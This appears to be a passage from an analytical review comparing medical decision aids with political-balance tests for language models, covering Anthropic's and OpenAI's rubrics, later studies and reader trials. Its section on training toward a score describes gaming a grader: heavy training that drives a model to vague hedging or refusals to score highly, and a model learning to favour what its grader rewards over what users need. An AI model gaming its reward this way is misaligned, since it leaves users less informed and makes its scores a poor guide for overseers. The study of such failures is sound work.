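The tailored chatbot's advantage over standard care was smaller and could be due to chance. The general chatbot therefore did no better than standard care, and possibly a little worse, even though experts had preferred its underlying model. With 14 patients in each group, this result is only suggestive. The outcome is also hard to interpret, because a patient who learns for the first time that potassium matters may feel a greater need for information even though she knows more.

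In a Croatian trial, breast cancer patients understood summaries written by ChatGPT about as well as Cochrane's own. *No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026) randomly assigned 133 patients to read one version or the other of plain-language summaries on exercise and on psychological support. A later analysis supported treating the two versions as equivalent. The trial had no group without a summary, so it can't show how much patients learned from either version. The patients also didn't have to ask the right question to get the text, a step at which many of the Oxford conversations went wrong.

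The closest result to the decision aid trials comes from a pilot of a chatbot that educates people about genetic testing for hereditary cancer. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports an average decisional conflict score of 33.4 with the chatbot and 53.3 in the comparison group, as well as lower regret with the chatbot. On a ten-point knowledge test, the reported gains were only 0.57 with the chatbot and 0.36 in the comparison group, and the comparison group's printed averages imply a gain of 0.98 instead. Patients who used the chatbot felt much surer, but there is no good evidence that they knew more. The developers did not report P values because the pilot was too small. Since some medical chatbots largely follow a script, the result should not count as evidence for or against language models in general.

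Language models have also begun to produce decision aids. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* presents a system that suggests up to two drug plans from a young patient's preferences and clinical data. Specialists, a second language model and patients evaluated it, but no trial has compared it with usual care. Its design would fit poorly with the IPDAS criteria, because patients cannot weigh options that the software has already ruled out. *Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making* (2023) is the registration of a trial that directly compares a chatbot with decision aid booklets in cataract patients. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* finds reason for cautious interest in AI, but not for a general claim that it improves shared decisions.

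### When there is no right answer

Unlike a trial of a decision aid, the Oxford trial used scenarios with right answers, which doctors had settled in advance. A man with a bleed on the brain needs an ambulance whatever he values, but whether a man should have a PSA test depends on his values. The researchers did not assess whether the chatbots gave both sides of a choice or whether people chose what suited them. A chatbot that described the lives PSA screening might save but left out the needless operations could score perfectly on diagnosis and urgency and still push men towards a test that some of them would have declined.

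Most studies of how models handle patients' values have not included patients. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four models on two clinical cases with 13 versions of what the patient cared about. It also tested ways to improve one model's responses, such as making it score every treatment against several criteria, much as the decision analysis exercises do. An experiment like this can reveal a model that recommends the same treatment to everybody, but it can't show whether patients would misread the recommendation or realize during the conversation that they mind the side effects more than they had thought.

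The participants at Oxford were not ill, either, and most real use is messier than a single scenario. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks and found that they repeatedly used language models to make sense of medical terms, prepare for appointments and negotiate decisions with their doctors. A later consultation may correct a patient's misunderstanding, but it may also reinforce it if the patient arrives convinced and the doctor is in a hurry. The effect of the Mayo Clinic aids similarly depended on the clinician who used them.

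A trial that matched the purpose of decision aids would therefore give participants a real choice with more than one reasonable option and let them discuss it with a chatbot. The researchers would then test whether participants had a balanced understanding of the options, using questions written before anyone had seen the conversations.

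## Tests of political balance in language models

Two people with the same facts can sensibly disagree about whether the government should pay everyone a basic income, just as two men can disagree about whether to have a PSA test. AI developers do not want their chatbots to push users towards one side of such questions, so they score the chatbots' answers for political balance. A person or a model grades each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, roughly as raters use IPDASi to score a leaflet.

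### Grading one pair of essays

Several research groups have adopted a test from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics in American politics. The prompts in each pair contain the same request, written from opposite sides. For example, one might be "Write a persuasive essay arguing that the government should pay everyone a basic income", and the other might be the same prompt with "should not" in place of "should".

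The model under test answers each prompt separately. A second model, the grader, then compares the two responses, judging essays on evidence and persuasiveness, stories on creativity and craft, and explanations on completeness, clarity and accuracy. It chooses A if the first response is better, B if the second is, and C if they are similarly helpful.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the test uses the grader's probability for C. Suppose the grader gives C a probability of 0.62, A 0.30 and B 0.08. The pair counts as even-handed, because the threshold in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes to the test, is 0.5. The model's score is the share of pairs that pass:

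$$\text{even-handedness}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with }P(C)>0.5}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

The grader also rates each answer on separate scales for refusals and opposing perspectives. Refusal rates ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. The opposing perspectives scale runs from 1 for a direct argument without caveats to 5 for an answer so hedged that its position is hard to find. Answers rated 4 or 5 count as acknowledging the other side, and 46% of Opus 4.1's did. An essay that explains the best counterargument and an essay too vague to argue anything can therefore both count.

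Anthropic checked the grader against other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But graders who pass most pairs will often agree by chance, and the reported kappa of 0.55 implies a chance agreement rate of about 82%. Some of the disagreements were about substance. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, whereas Claude failed such pairs.

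### What the criteria cover

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades each answer on its own. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, each in five versions that range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults and gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users show signs of political bias, but that figure is hard to interpret because most replies have nothing to do with politics.

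Most of the criteria in both tests are presentational, since a grader needs only the prompt and the answer to check them.

| Test | Criterion | Presentational? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Similar evidence and persuasiveness | Yes |
| Anthropic | Similar accuracy, for explanations | No, the grader has to know the facts |
| Anthropic | Opposing perspectives | Yes |
| Anthropic | Refusals | Yes |
| OpenAI | Dismissing the user's view | Yes |
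| OpenAI | Amplifying the user's view | Yes |
| OpenAI | Giving political opinions as the model's own | Yes |
| OpenAI | Covering one side more than the others | Partly, the grader has to know what is missing |
| OpenAI | Refusing without a good reason | Yes |

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of Anthropic's grading instructions in which the core question about persuasiveness is "whether someone reading it would be convinced". The grader therefore has to guess the effect on readers, and nobody checks that guess against real readers.

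Anthropic's paired test also differs from a decision aid checklist because it judges balance across two essays, and hardly any user will read both. The checklist judges a single document, which one patient reads. A man who asks for the case for a basic income may get a strong, one-sided essay, and the model can still score full marks if it would have written an equally strong essay for a neighbour who asked for the opposite case. This is fair to both men, since each gets what he asked for, but neither necessarily learns anything about the other side.

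Two essays can also leave out the same fact. Paying $1,500 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost some $4.7 trillion a year, before any savings on other benefits. If neither essay mentions this cost, they may still be equally persuasive and equally well supported, and the grader can choose C.

### Scores in 2026

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, ran Anthropic's prompts on newer models and added two measures. Both use pairs of topics that play similar roles on the left and the right, such as gun control and the Second Amendment. Sentiment consistency measures whether a model treats both topics with the same rhetoric. A judge model scores it using a list of 38 techniques, such as selective caveats. Helpfulness consistency measures whether the answers are direct and substantial.

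| Model | Even-handedness | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training for balance | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

GPT-5.5 looks balanced on one measure and badly slanted on another. Phan and colleagues found that it listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticize Christianity, from the cover-up of abuse to political authoritarianism, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticized particular laws and movements.

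Even-handedness and sentiment consistency scores differ in level but rank the four large models in the same order. Two unrelated tests would produce the same order one time in 24, so this is only weak evidence that they measure something in common. Grok 4 scored 96% and Grok 4.3 scored 53%, but the drop may not be a real change because the two studies used different graders and perhaps different settings.

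Amayuelas and colleagues applied Anthropic's method to 11 smaller or older models in 16 languages and found that 85.5% of 12,318 pairs were even-handed. The share depended heavily on the judge. When three judge models graded the same set of pairs, it ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, and the judge from Cohere rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other judges did.

All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. When a pair of answers was uneven, the supportive answer was better about 11.5 times as often as the critical one. Some of this is surely slant. But the grader compares the strength of the evidence, and the evidence is not equally strong on both sides of every question. A model that cites good studies for a climate policy claim and finds few against it may fail the test because it reported the research accurately. To pass, it would have to weaken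 one answer or overstate the evidence in the other.

### Answers that readers call fair

Researchers have asked readers about political balance on a larger scale than is usual in decision aid research. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 Americans, asked where they stood on four of 20 issues, and had them rate one AI answer on each. Some answers were a model's default output. For others, the researchers told GPT-5.4 to argue one side or to write one short paragraph for each side. Participants did not know how each answer had been produced. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

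| Answer by GPT-5.4 | Readers on the conservative side | Readers on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

People who disagree about an issue can thus approve of the same balanced answer, usually almost as much as they approve of one that takes their side. One exception was abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side.

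Agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" fell by 2% or less when readers got a balanced answer instead of one that argued their own side. Many readers, then, found an answer that left out the other side about as fair as one that included it. Stray and colleagues found that ratings on all their questions, including those on approval, bias and fairness, were closely correlated, so readers who called an answer fair may have meant little more than that they liked it.

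Other studies suggest that wording and expectations affect such ratings. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers used more words like "balance" and "complex", and readers trusted them more. At least one of the neutral answers also gave strong arguments from both sides, so readers may have been right to trust them more. But a model can use such words without giving strong arguments from both sides. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, warns that what users see as neutral may not be correct.

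In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each read a page that described one of six models accurately, oversold it or undersold it, and then work with that model. Their ratings afterwards still reflected the description. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that warning people that a chatbot was biased against their party made it less persuasive.

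Stray and colleagues measure approval because, in their view, the point of neutrality is to keep the trust of people on both sides. Approval is the right outcome for that purpose, but it doesn't measure what readers have understood.

### What readers think and know afterwards

The closest thing to a randomized trial of balance is a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own chatbot platform and paid about 3,000 people to discuss social media with its chatbot. The chatbot gave half of them a balanced account of social media's pros and cons, and the other half a more positive one. The people who got the positive account ended up more favourable to social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later.

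The main experiment shows how much this depends on the topic coming up. For eight weeks, the chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against each participant's view of a basic income. Opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. About 40% of the participants never had a conversation that mentioned the subject. If the effect fell entirely on the other 60%, their average shift was still only 0.034/0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations.

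These figures measure opinions, and people can change their opinions because they have been misled or because they have learned something. For example, a supporter of a basic income may reasonably become less keen after hearing the cost for the first time. The figures therefore show that answers affect readers' opinions, but not which answers leave readers better informed.

A few experiments measured knowledge or beliefs directly. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized trials with a total of 2,858 people. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of the topics with a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. Knowledge rose by almost the same amount with either tool. According to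 the UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers led the work, this was still true when the researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

The persuasive chatbot would presumably score lower on a balance rubric, yet its users learned just as much. Either slant does little harm to knowledge, or a test of separate claims does not detect the harm. For example, a reader could get every claim about immigration right and still not know why anyone holds the opposite view.

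*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measured that missing part. Five hundred people estimated what the other party's supporters think about environmental policy, talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of that party, and estimated again. Their estimates became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, though part of the gain may come from answering the same six questions twice. Democrats started with larger misperceptions and gained more, a pattern like the one in the trials of probability scores.

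This chatbot was designed to be one-sided, so it would have failed any test that requires both sides in one answer. It seems to have improved its users' understanding by supplying the side they lacked. The answer that most improves a reader's understanding therefore depends on what she already knows, so a grader who sees only the text cannot identify it.

### When the score becomes the target

Developers also train models to be balanced. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for answers that fit a list of written traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A 2026 update from Anthropic describes the same approach, reinforced by instructions at the start of each conversation. OpenAI built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. Neither company says it uses its published score as the reward, so it is unclear how closely the training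 follows the test. The training in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) clearly overlaps with Anthropic's test, which the researchers chose as their measure of success. They wrote 3,240 new prompt pairs for training in the test's 60 categories and nine task types.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Let $r(y)$ be the score of answer $y$ and $U(y)$ the understanding it gives a reader. In a standard idealization, training of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\lambda r(y)}$, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. Average understanding changes at the rate

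$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[U]=\operatorname{cov}_\lambda(U,r).$$

More training therefore helps readers only while the model's higher-scoring answers leave them better informed than its lower-scoring ones. This is a form of predictive validity, but it has to hold after training as well as before, because training can make a score that initially predicted understanding well stop doing so.

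The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. One-sided answers score 0 on a test of political balance and leave 40% of readers with a balanced understanding. Substantial answers that explain both sides score 0.8 and leave 70% with a balanced understanding. Vague answers about a "complex issue" offend nobody and score 1.0, but leave only 45% with a balanced understanding.

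| Training | One-sided | Substantial | Vague | Average score | Readers with a balanced understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.32 | 52% |
| Light (λ = 2) | 23% | 74% | 3% | 0.62 | 62% |
| Heavy (λ = 30) | 0% | 9% | 91% | 0.98 | 47% |

Light training helps because it mostly replaces one-sided answers with substantial ones. Heavy training pushes the score almost to its maximum but leaves readers worse off than before. A researcher who checked the rubric on the untrained model would have found that its scores predicted understanding and might have approved it as a target.

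Phan and colleagues report a failure of this kind. Training for balanced rhetoric alone drives a model towards uniform caution, so that it gains points by hedging, refusing and presenting both sides without answering the question. Training for helpfulness alone has the opposite fault, as the model commits itself to whatever stance the prompt invites. Their remedy was to multiply the reward for balance by a reward for substance:

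$$r=r_{\text{balance}}\times r_{\text{substance}}.$$

An empty answer then earns little or nothing, however neutral it sounds. They combined this with separate training for helpfulness. About 1,000 prompts were enough for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, to outperform every larger model they tested on all three measures in the table above.

Phan and colleagues took sensible precautions, such as using one model as the judge in training and another for the final scores. But a small model is very unlikely to have become a better guide to politics than Gemini 3.1 Pro in every respect after 1,000 prompts, and no readers took part in the study. The definition of balance is also weak because it depends on two examples written by a model, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The judge gives most credit to answers midway between them, so the midpoint shifts if one example is more extreme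 than the other. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus position.

A model trained on a balance rubric might also learn to predict which answers its grader will score highly. It could then give those answers even when it has evidence that users need something else.

### From decision aids to AI

One reason the lesson from decision aids may apply to AI is that balance rubrics, like most of IPDASi, score features that a grader can see in the text. The table of criteria above supports this comparison, with accuracy as the main exception.

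The argument also holds only if readers can misunderstand a text that has such features. The mammogram leaflet shows that they can. In the Oxford trial, users often missed a correct diagnosis on their screens, so people can also fail to take in what a good answer contains. Neither example concerns politics, but politics seems unlikely to make readers more careful.

Nobody has shown that higher scores go with better understanding. The one direct test for decision aids covered a single dimension and was inconclusive. For political balance, none of the studies described here compared rubric scores with what readers understood. A high balance score is therefore not yet good evidence of a balanced understanding. The score may still predict understanding, and the social media experiment gives some reason to expect a link, since readers of slanted and balanced answers came away with different views.

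Some differences between leaflets and chatbots weaken the comparison. A leaflet is the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot can respond to the person using it. If the man who asked for the case for a basic income wonders how the government would pay for it, he can ask. People could therefore learn much more from a chatbot than from any leaflet, but only if they know what to ask. The chance to ask follow-up questions also makes scores for single replies less informative, and both Anthropic's test and Phan and colleagues' measures assess only one reply to one prompt.

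Answers also vary with the wording of the question. Amayuelas and colleagues gave models neutral requests to write about a topic, then measured where each passage fell between the same model's arguments for and against. About 88% of the variation was between prompts to the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. A model's average score can therefore be reliable even when the answer a particular user gets is far from it.

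The work required is a stronger objection. Scoring the aids from 107 trials would take hundreds of hours, and researchers cannot easily rerun the trials. But a developer can produce two versions of a chatbot in an afternoon and test both on thousands of people. Stray and colleagues collected 208,152 ratings in one study. Evidence about readers is therefore much easier to collect for AI than for decision aids, so the lack of it is harder to excuse for AI.

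Training optimizes a score much harder than leaflet writers do. A writer using the IPDAS checklist may revise a leaflet a few times and will probably notice if it has become useless to patients. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model after every batch of scored answers, and it corrects useless answers only if the score penalizes them. A loophole that few leaflet writers would exploit can therefore become a model's usual way of answering. The risk that high scores hide poor answers is more serious for AI than for decision aids when developers train on something close to the rubric, and less serious when they use the rubric only as an occasional check.

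### Testing readers directly

To choose the questions for a test of readers' understanding, experts and committed people from both sides of each issue could agree on what a well-informed person should know. They would do this before seeing the chatbot's answers. For a basic income, the list might include the approximate yearly cost, what trials have found about its effect on work, and the best argument on each side in words that side's supporters would accept.

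Researchers would then randomly assign people to talk freely with one of several versions of a chatbot or to use a search engine, as Luettgau and colleagues did. Participants would take the test afterwards without access to the conversation, and again some weeks later. Researchers should record confidence separately from knowledge, as in *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with a chatbot in the United States and India. Someone who became more confident without learning anything would then not count as a success.

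The score should not let knowledge of one side make up for ignorance of the other. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the shares of questions about each side that a reader answers correctly, a simple measure is

$$B=\min(K_1,K_2).$$

A reader who gets 80% for one side and 30% for the other scores 30%, and a reader who gets 55% for both scores 55%, although both average 55%.

To find out whether a rubric predicts this outcome, comparing existing models would not be enough. With 11 models, a correlation has to reach 0.60 to be statistically significant, and the models differ in many ways besides balance. It would be better to take one model and produce versions that score high and low on the rubric, including a version trained hard to maximize it. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions, with an 80% chance of success, takes

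$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.1^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

people in each group, or about 3,100 in all. Velez and colleagues randomized 3,160. If the version with the highest rubric score left readers with no better understanding than the ordinary one, or a worse one, developers would know to stop training on the rubric before that point.
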